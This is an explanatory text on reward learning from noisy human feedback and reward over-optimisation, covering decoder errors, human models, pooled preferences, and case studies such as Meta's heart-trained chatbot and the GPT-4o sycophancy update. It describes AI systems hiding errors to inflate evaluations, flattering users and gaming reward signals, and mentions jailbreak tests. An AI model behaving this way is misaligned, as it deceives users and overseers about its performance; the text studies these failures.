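For example, a robot might be able to either sort another object or switch itself off, which ends the episode. If it sorts a fraction $p$ of objects correctly, sorting another is worth $2p - 1$ on average, so it should continue only if $p$ is above 0.5. With a lenient decoder, where $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.4$, the average decoded reward is $0.5(2p-1) + 0.3$, which is positive whenever $p$ is above 0.2. A robot that sorts only 40% of objects correctly will therefore keep going, although its owner would rather it stopped.

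A harsh decoder, with $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.1$, has the opposite effect. The robot continues only if it gets more than 80% of its choices right, so one that gets 60% right switches itself off when it should continue. Both decoders preserve the order of single outcomes.

### Errors that depend on behaviour

People seldom react with the same error rates to everything an agent does. Suppose that the robot has two ways of sorting. Method X is slow and quiet, and gets 90% of objects right. It bores the owner, so the decoder misses 30% of the successes ($a = 0.3$) and mistakes 10% of the failures for successes ($b = 0.1$). In method Y, the robot throws objects across the room and gets 70% right. The successes delight her ($a = 0.05$), but she also laughs at half of the misses ($b = 0.5$). The two methods earn these shares of positive readings:

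$$X:\ 0.9(0.7) + 0.1(0.1) = 0.64 \qquad Y:\ 0.7(0.95) + 0.3(0.5) = 0.815$$

The robot wrongly learns to throw, and more data makes this mistake more likely. After ten tries of each method, Y will have more positive readings about 75% of the time, and after 100 tries of each, more than 99% of the time.

A decoder's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether an agent will learn the right behaviour. The decoder in this example misreads 28% of the outcomes of X and 18.5% of those of Y. A less accurate decoder that misread 40% of the outcomes of each would give X 58% positive readings and Y 54%, and the robot would eventually choose correctly.

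### Correcting the readings

If the error rates are known, a program can undo the bias. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replace each reading with a corrected value that equals the hidden reward on average. For rewards of +1 and −1, their formula simplifies to

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - (b-a)}{1-a-b}$$

With the error rates of method X, a positive reading counts as +2 and a negative one as about −1.33. A good outcome then averages $0.7(2) - 0.3(1.33) = 1$, which is its true reward. With more than two reward levels, the error rates form a *confusion matrix* $C$, whose entry $c_{jk}$ is the probability that the decoder outputs level $k$ when the true level is $j$. If $R$ lists the true levels, the corrected values are $C^{-1}R$.

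The correction makes individual readings more variable. With $a = b = 0.45$, every reading becomes +10 or −10, and the average takes many readings to settle. As $a + b$ approaches 1, the corrected values grow without limit, and at 1 the correction is undefined.

In practice, somebody also has to estimate the error rates. Wang and colleagues propose an algorithm that collects many readings of the same action in the same state, takes the most common reading as the truth, and counts the rest as errors. This works only if the action always has the same true reward in that state, because otherwise the algorithm can't distinguish a misreading from a real change in the outcome. Most of the readings must also be right. If the owner usually laughs when the robot knocks over a cup, the algorithm will record knocking over cups as good and treat her few frowns as mistakes.

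Wang and colleagues tested the correction on computer games, with a program that changed the rewards at random. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole and gets +1 for each step, up to 200. At a noise level of 0.7, one standard agent scored 17 with uncorrected rewards, 186 with rewards corrected using known error rates, and 189 with rewards corrected using estimated ones. The score of 17 probably comes from the added constant. If 70% of the +1 rewards arrived as −1, the average reward per step would be −0.4, and the agent would do best to let the pole fall immediately.

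The results were less consistent across five Atari games. At a noise level of 0.3, the estimated correction raised scores by 81% on average, but in one game, Seaquest, the score fell from 409 to 262.

The program in these tests changed rewards with fixed probabilities, as the correction assumes. No single pair of error rates could fix the wrong choice between X and Y, because the correction subtracts the same constant from every reading and divides by the same positive number, which can't change which method has the higher average. Separate error rates for X and Y would recover their true averages, 0.8 and 0.4, but measuring those rates would require knowing which outcomes were actually good under each method.

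*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to continuous rewards and to errors that change which policy is best. In its model, the probability of each error still depends only on the true reward, so it doesn't cover an owner who laughs at thrown cups but not at dropped ones when both have the same true reward.

### How choices reveal rewards

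Many systems ask people which of two behaviours they prefer, and work out the rewards from their answers. This requires a *human model*, an assumption about how a person's hidden reward produces the feedback that the system observes. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, write as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{u(A)}}{e^{u(A)} + e^{u(B)}}$$

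where $u$ is the value that the person places on each option. The Boltzmann model applies the same idea to any number of options, and adds a *rationality parameter*, $\beta$. The probability of choosing an option with value $Q$ is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$. Xu and colleagues' model of the people who watched the maze had this form, with $1/\alpha$ in place of $\beta$.

When $\beta$ is 0, the person chooses at random. As $\beta$ grows, she gets closer to always choosing the better option. Suppose the owner chooses between having the robot bin a can, worth 2, and having it do nothing, worth 0. She chooses the can 50% of the time if $\beta$ is 0, 73% if it is 0.5, 88% if it is 1, and 99.8% if it is 3. She also makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value. With $\beta = 1$, she chooses doing nothing over binning a cup (worth −1) only 73% of the time.

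The learner runs this calculation backwards. If she chooses the can 88% of the time, the odds are about 7.4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, so the difference in value must be $2/\beta$. The learner can't determine $\beta$ from the choices alone, because doubling $\beta$ and halving all the rewards gives the same predictions.

This ambiguity is harmless if the owner judges everything with equal care. But suppose she watches cups closely ($\beta = 3$), because she has to fish them out of the bin, and cans less closely ($\beta = 0.5$). A learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ for both will infer that a can is worth 1 and a cup −3, when the true values are 2 and −1. The robot should bin an object if the probability that it is a can is above one third, but with the inferred values it will wait until that probability is above three quarters, so it will leave many cans on the table.

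A person's mistakes can also help the learner. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that wins a prize or loses 10 with equal probability. Someone who never makes mistakes prefers the prize to safety and safety to the loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11. Her choices between these outcomes reveal their order but not their sizes, so the learner can't tell whether the gamble is worth taking. If she sometimes chooses wrongly, and does so less often when the options differ more in value, the learner can infer the relative sizes from how often she makes mistakes.

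### Preferences that follow regret

The Boltzmann model needs a value for each behaviour that the person compares. Most systems use the sum of the rewards during the clip she watches. Knox and colleagues argue that people also consider where a clip starts and ends. Their alternative is *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable effects, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

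$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum_{\sigma} r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the return that a perfect agent would get from state $s$. Regret resembles the advantage that COACH relies on, but it compares actions with the best policy instead of the agent's present one.

Suppose that a robot earns 2 for delivering a can and loses 0.1 for each step, and that it is holding a can four steps from the bin. In one clip it takes two steps towards the bin, and in another it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip add up to −0.2, so a model based on summed reward predicts that the owner will be indifferent. The first clip has no regret and the second has a regret of 0.4, so the regret model predicts that she will prefer the first clip 60% of the time.

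Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people on Mechanical Turk to test which model describes people better. The participants first learned a delivery game in which a van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, with smaller costs for each type of road. They then compared pairs of short clips. On held-out data, the prediction error (cross-entropy) was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the summed-reward model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These errors roughly correspond to giving people's actual choices a typical probability of 57% and 54%, so neither model predicted individual choices very well.

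When the researchers trained agents on these preferences, the regret model needed less data to produce near-optimal behaviour, but with large training sets both models produced it every time. The regret model assumes that people can recognise good play, which is easier in a delivery game than in a task where they lack expertise.

The summed-reward model has a further problem when episodes vary in length. Adding a constant to the reward for every step adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so the preferences fit the reward equally well with or without the constant. But if the constant turns a penalty for each step into a positive reward, the agent will avoid the goal, much as praise kept the can robot circling. Knox and colleagues say that this problem arose dramatically in their experiments, and suggest that it may partly explain why many researchers force every episode to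 have the same length. Their model can be used to distinguish the two cases because regret depends on which policy is best.

### When the human model is wrong

Every model of human behavior is only approximately right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, an error in the model, however small, can lead a program to infer a badly wrong reward from a person's actions. If actions vary continuously, this can happen even when the person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every state.

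Their construction gives the person a habit that affects only a very narrow range of actions. Suppose that actions are numbers between 0 and 1, and the program observes a single action, 0.9. It infers that the person's reward favours high numbers. But she might prefer low numbers and have a strong habit of choosing values very close to 0.9. Because the range is so narrow, the habit barely changes her overall behaviour, but it completely changes what the one observed action implies about her reward. Hong and colleagues regard this as unlikely in practice, since the habit has to match the data exactly.

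They also proved a more encouraging result. Let $\theta^*$ be the numbers that define the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ the program's estimate of them. Let $\pi^*$ be the person's real behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ the behaviour that the model assumes. Then

$$E\left[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\,E_s\left[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant $c$ describes how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the reward moves away from the best-fitting one. The left-hand side is a squared error, so halving the bound on the typical error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

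The result requires that increasing a reward never reverses its effect on behaviour. If a higher reward for recycling makes the owner less likely to leave a can on the table, a still higher reward must not make her more likely to leave it there. Hong and colleagues show that this condition can fail even in a simple navigation problem.

They tested the idea with 10 people who played a version of Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. A program had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that assumed competent pilots would tend to put the pad in the wrong place. The researchers gradually mixed the players' real behaviour into the program's model, and the error in the inferred position fell as the model improved. They could do this because they had trained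 an imitation of these same players. The reward in this test was a single number, while an owner's wishes about her kitchen would need many more.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied larger errors in the human model. They simulated people with known biases, such as optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, and measured how well a program could infer their rewards. When the program wrongly treated a biased person as a Boltzmann chooser, its inferences were sometimes worse than the prior it started with. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she hasn't considered a larger one further away. The program takes this as evidence that the larger reward is worth little to her. Assuming the right type of bias often gave better inferences than the Boltzmann assumption, even when the assumed strength of the bias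 was wrong.

Biased behaviour was sometimes more informative than perfect behaviour when the program modelled it correctly. In a driving simulation, the program had to infer which of four reward functions a driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic similarly whatever their reward, so the program learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. From their behaviour, the program gave the true reward a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for guessing. All of these drivers were simulated, and a program would need an accurate model of a real person's biases to benefit from them.

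The findings of Hong and colleagues are compatible with those of Chan and colleagues. Small errors in the model of the person usually do limited damage, but the standard Boltzmann assumption is a large error when the person has a strong bias.

### Pooling people who differ

Human models usually describe one person, whereas the preference data for language models come from many people. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the learner's input *hidden context*. It includes who gave the answer, what criterion they used and what mood they were in.

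They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information has a value of 10 to the 20% of users who need it and -1 to the other 80%, who find it annoying. Its average value is $0.2(10) - 0.8(1) = 1.2$, so the chatbot should include it. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so a reward model trained on them gives higher scores to answers that omit it. If users had given numerical ratings that accurately reflected these values, a standard regression would have recovered the average of 1.2.

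Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on pooled comparisons ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair of options is equally likely to be compared. Under this rule, the ranking of two options can depend on a third.

Suppose a family of five votes on when the robot should sort the rubbish. Three people prefer after dinner, then morning, then night. The other two prefer morning, then night, then after dinner.

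| Option | Chance of beating "after dinner" | Chance of beating "morning" | Chance of beating "night" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After dinner | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Morning | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Night | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

Morning wins, although most of the family prefer after dinner. Without the night option, after dinner would win by 0.6 to 0.4. The choice of behaviours to compare can therefore change what the robot learns, even if nobody's preferences change. The three could also make after dinner win by pretending to like morning least, which would lower morning's average to 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators in general may have a similar incentive to misreport their preferences.

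Hidden context does less harm when it adds the same kind of random variation to every option, because the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average value. In general, though, no method can recover the average values from comparisons alone, however many people provide them.

### Disagreement in language-model data

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theory on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. People compared pairs of chatbot replies, choosing the more helpful reply in half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

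| Training data | How often the model preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | How often it picked the more helpful reply to a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model's training data did not indicate which criterion each label reflected. When the researchers trained a model to estimate a range of values for each reply instead of a single number, the text of the replies accounted for 53% of the variation in value in the combined data, compared with 89% and 77% in the separate halves. This measure detected the mixture even though the training data did not identify it. In one version, scoring each reply by the low end of its range reduced the preference for harmful answers to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness.

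*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely a reward model follows the labels in the same dataset by comparing an open-source model before and after it trained on the 160,800 pairs. Its agreement with the human labels rose from 57% to 74%, so it still scored the rejected reply higher in 26% of the pairs. In 8% of the pairs, it had agreed with the label before training and disagreed afterwards.

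To investigate these disagreements, Revel and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 Turbo judge the replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. It agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of those it had ranked wrongly both times. They conclude that ambiguous entries in the dataset are partly responsible. Some of the labels may be mistakes. But GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model could share a bias, and a single reward model couldn't match every label in a dataset with two criteria even if each label were correct. The 26% is therefore not an estimate of how often the human labels are wrong.

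The disagreements also depended on content, so they don't behave like constant noise. The reward model disagreed with the label more often when the rejected reply had attractive qualities, such as a positive tone. Rewriting replies to sound more positive made disagreement more common. A chatbot trained on such a reward model could earn reward by sounding cheerful, as the can robot did by throwing things.

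### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Even a careful person with clear preferences will give misleading feedback if she can't see everything that matters. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who sees only some observations, $o$, and forms a belief, $B(s \mid o)$, about the full course of events, $s$. If $G(s)$ is the true return, the evaluator compares behaviours by the return she expects given what she saw:

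$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\,G(s)$$

When each course of events always produces the same observations, a standard learner with unlimited comparisons recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to an added constant, so an agent trained to maximise it learns to produce whatever looks best.

The main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a working installation is worth +1, a failed one −1, and an untouched system 0, and the assistant succeeds 30% of the time. If the user sees neither a success message nor an error, she thinks there is an 80% chance the assistant left the system alone and a 20% chance it hid a failure, so she values what she sees at −0.2.

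| What the assistant does | How good it looks | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the system alone | −0.2 | 0 |
| Tries, and shows any error | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 0.16 | −0.4 |

If the user had full information, she would want the assistant to leave the system alone. Training on her feedback teaches the assistant to try to change it anyway and hide the failures. She makes no random mistakes and allows for hidden errors, but she underestimates how often they occur.

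Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent makes people overestimate its performance more than they would if it followed the best policy. In *overjustification*, the agent gives up some true reward to correct an unfavourable impression. An assistant might fill the screen with detailed logs to show that it is working, and the can robot might hold up every can for its owner to inspect before binning it. Lang and colleagues prove that, when observations are deterministic, an agent that maximises $G_{\text{obs}}$ but is not optimal for the true reward must show at least one of these behaviours.

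The learner can do better if it knows what the evaluator believes after each observation. In some cases, her feedback then determines the true return up to a constant, as it would if she could see everything. In others, very different returns fit the same feedback, and the agent can still perform arbitrarily badly. An evaluator who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its effects would give correct feedback without observing anything, but nobody knows the exact policy of an agent that is still learning.

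## What strong optimisation does to a noisy reward

The errors described so far are already in the feedback when the agent starts learning, and training can make them worse. The agent looks for behaviour with a high decoded reward. A behaviour can score highly because it is good or because an error raised its score, and a more thorough search finds more behaviours of both kinds.

### The best of sixteen

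Suppose the can robot's software generates 16 plans for clearing the table, a reward model scores each one, and the robot carries out the plan with the highest score. This is *best-of-n sampling*, one of the simplest ways to optimise a reward. In this example, each plan's true quality is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model's error is an independent draw from the same distribution, and the score is the sum of the two.

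The scores have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, so the winning score averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance of the scores, so on average each makes up half of the winning score, about 1.25. If the robot could measure quality without error, the plan it picked would have a quality of about 1.77 on average.

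Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If the quality $X$ and the error $Z$ are independent and normal, both with mean 0, a plan with score $s$ has an expected quality of

$$E[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

Raising the variance of the error to 4 increases the winning plan's average score to about 3.9 but lowers its average true value to 0.79.

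More searching still helps in this example. The best of 1,000 plans scores about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3. Gao and colleagues point out that if independent normal error were the only problem, true quality would always rise with the score. When quality falls in an experiment, there must be some other kind of error, and they mainly suspect error that grows as behaviour becomes unusual. For example, longer answers might be better throughout a reward model's training data. The model then gives high scores to very long answers too, although the extra words have stopped helping. The training data contained no answers of that length, because only a strong optimiser produces them.

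### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

A reward model is likely to be most accurate on behaviour like that in its training data. Developers of language models therefore often penalise the new policy, $\pi$, for moving away from the starting policy, $\pi_0$. They maximise

$$E_\pi[r] - \beta\,D_{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0)$$

where $r$ is the decoded reward, $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, and $\beta$ now sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this rule multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Answers that the starting policy almost never gives stay rare unless their reward is very high.

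Best-of-n sampling has no explicit penalty, but its divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This is 1.8 when n is 16 and 5.9 when n is 1,000.

The penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as their size grows. Financial returns are a familiar example of heavy tails. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

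Suppose the error exceeds any number $t$ above 1 with probability $1/t^3$. A new policy could raise the total probability of outputs with an error above $t$ to $5/t$ and leave nearly everything else unchanged. This raises the average decoded reward by more than 5, whatever the value of $t$.

| Error of the favoured outputs | Share of the starting policy's outputs | Share of the new policy's outputs | KL divergence |
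|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 1 in a million | 5% | 0.49 |
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.5% | 0.07 |
| Above 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.05% | 0.01 |

The gain in decoded reward stays above 5 while the penalty shrinks towards zero. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the favoured outputs are of average quality, so the whole gain is error. With normal errors, the penalty would be large. Favouring outputs with an error above 10 would give a divergence of about 26, and favouring even larger errors would increase it further.

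Kwa and colleagues also proved that relaxing the penalty raises the true quality of the best policy without limit when quality and error are independent, both are light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. This agrees with the example of the 16 plans, where a wider search always helped.

To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open-source reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments and 16,000 chatbot replies, and the scores mostly looked normally distributed, although one set was ambiguous. They also searched for text that would get a very high score from one of the models. A policy that used the best text from this search 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so the penalty would discourage it. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and other reward models may behave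 differently.

The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and training may never find one. Some rewards read from people can't have extreme errors because their range is limited. Examples are a button press worth +1 or −1 and the reward of $1-p$ that Kim and colleagues computed from brain signals. A reward model that can output any number can still have extreme errors.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that stricter selection will keep improving quality, because in practice errors usually depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the reward model scores very good and very bad options perfectly but makes large errors on middling ones. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But middling options with large positive errors get almost all of the highest scores, so stricter selection stops improving quality.

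### The over-optimisation curves

*Over-optimisation* means training on a decoded reward past the point where the hidden reward stops rising with it. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure its course in detail for language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced people with a large reward model, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score stood in for the hidden reward and, unlike a real one, was available at every stage.

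The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first formula applies to best-of-n sampling and the second to reinforcement learning. In both, $\alpha$ describes the early improvement and $\beta$ describes how quickly it wears off. Their values differ between the two methods. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the penalty.

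With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gain of 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain falls to zero at $d = 5$, but reaching that point would require choosing from roughly 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step and can move it much further from its starting point.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both reduced over-optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A language model with five times as many parameters started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

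Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could depend on their training settings. A more important limitation is that the experiment used a gold model in place of a person. It measured the gap between that model and the reward models trained to imitate it, but not the further gap between the labels people give and what they want.

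*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, even though these methods have no separate reward model to exploit. The quality measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted it well. A parabola in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact formula may not mean much. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

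The early curves also left open how the amount of feedback limits the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an answer from a simplified model, in which the qualities of possible answers are independent normal draws. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

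The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If $K$ is smaller, the policy hasn't moved far enough to use the information in the comparisons. If $\log M$ is smaller, moving further can't add real quality, because the comparisons don't contain enough information about which answers are best. Extra comparisons help surprisingly little because the limit depends on the logarithm of their number. Doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, from 1,000 to a trillion.

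Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they measured the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers. The square root of $\log M$ explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels were exact, and still about 95% when random noise flipped 33.6% of them. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ without the square root fitted just as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula.

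The flipped labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, so mistakes were most common between answers of similar quality. An owner who laughs at thrown cups makes a different kind of mistake, and collecting more comparisons from that owner would only reinforce it. The researchers leave tests with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work.

A decoded reward does not always bring an initial improvement. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a language model in legal reasoning with a designed reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 scored answers, this reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. The correlation between the two was also close to zero. A reward can therefore be useless from the first step of training, and its rising curve alone does not show whether the model is improving.

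### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on conversations with real users of Meta's chatbot to predict the probability that a message would receive a heart. Because hearts are rare, they built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had one. Each example contained a message and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. On later conversations, the model gave a message with a heart a higher score than one without in 85% of random pairs.

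Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot with 70 billion parameters. All three used a reward model for helpfulness with a weight of 0.7 and another for safety with a weight of 0.3. The heart model had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one. At each step, the program generated four replies, picked the best and trained the chatbot on it, with a KL penalty to limit how far the chatbot drifted. The researchers randomly assigned real users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

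| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the heart model | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Predicted probability of a heart | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in hearts from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The training worked in the sense that users gave more hearts. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where hearts were already most common. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks.

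The heart-trained versions also tended to end the conversation. Farewells were common among the messages with hearts, and the chatbot learned to produce them. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the aggressive version said goodbye every time. In another example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

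The word "bye" can account for only a small part of the extra hearts. If messages containing it were still twice as likely as average to get a heart, its more frequent use in the aggressive version would have raised the number of hearts by about 2%, whereas the actual rise was 28%. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone, and some perhaps from closing remarks that didn't use the word.

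Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, although their introduction says that training maintained helpfulness. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness model's scores have no natural zero, so the differences between scores are more meaningful. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry model used to train the helpfulness model, the gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version means that the baseline's reply would win about 56% of comparisons, which is a modest loss on any single reply. The rate of safety violations also rose slightly, from 11.4% to 12.8% for the moderate version and 12.7% for the aggressive one.

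Before this experiment, the researchers had compared the heart model's predictions with live results for ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The correlation was 0.95, and they concluded that Meta could use the model to decide which versions to release. But the correlation doesn't show that the model stays valid under optimisation, because Meta hadn't trained any of the ten versions directly on hearts. Any high scores among them were a by-product of other changes, while a chatbot trained on the score can raise it in ways that none of them did, such as constant farewells.

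The three-way test is better evidence on that question. The predicted probabilities rose by 18% and 33%, compared with live increases of 9.7% and 28%. Both predictions fall within the 95% confidence intervals for the live results, which run from about 1% to 19% and from 19% to 37%. The true intervals are probably somewhat wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even when several come from the same person. So the heart model may have kept predicting hearts fairly well. The bigger problem was that hearts didn't reliably indicate a useful reply, which even perfect predictions of hearts wouldn't have fixed.

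Han and colleagues don't report how many users of each version came back, despite the earlier link between hearts and staying active. They judge the moderate version a healthy balance and suggest rewarding hearts only for replies that also score well on helpfulness.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice is called *sycophancy*.

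Among other changes, the update used fresher data, changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says it believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A new signal can do this even if the old one stays the same. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on thumbs, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs have a weight of $w$ and the primary signal has the remaining $1-w$, the honest reply scores $0.8 - 0.5w$ and the flattering one $0.6 + 0.3w$. Training then favours flattery when $w$ is above 0.25. OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights.

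Several checks did not reveal the problem. OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a live comparison, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the test results and the user comparison instead.

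The live comparison was a poor test for this fault because OpenAI judges such comparisons partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and do well in a test based on the same ratings. Meta's test would have had the same weakness if the researchers had counted only hearts, because the aggressive version would have won easily.

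OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI's update is a plausible example of over-optimising user ratings, but not a demonstrated one. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI writes that each of the changes "may have played a part". It says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and that this likely amplified the shift, but it doesn't describe an experiment that removed the thumbs signal and left the other changes in place. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

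### Why a slight taste for agreement matters

Independent evidence suggests that people's ratings favour agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed existing human comparisons of chatbot replies and found that a reply was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models trained on people's choices sometimes preferred a persuasive reply that endorsed a mistake to a correct one. Using such a reward model to choose replies sometimes made them less truthful. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists sycophantic agreement, padded answers and invented reasoning as ways a model's score can rise without its quality improving.

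Even a slight bias of this kind can have a large effect after training. Suppose two replies are equally good, but one agrees with the user, and raters choose it 57% of the time. In a Bradley-Terry model, this gives the agreeable reply a reward about 0.3 higher. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies a reply's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the agreeable reply rise by a factor of $e^{3}$, or about 20. A model that initially gave each reply half the time will then give the agreeable one about 95% of the time.

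No rater in this example has a strong preference for agreement, and the reward model was fitted correctly. More comparisons would estimate the bias more precisely but would not remove it. A stronger penalty would reduce its effect, and with $\beta = 1$ the model would agree only 57% of the time. However, the penalty would shrink real improvements in the same way.

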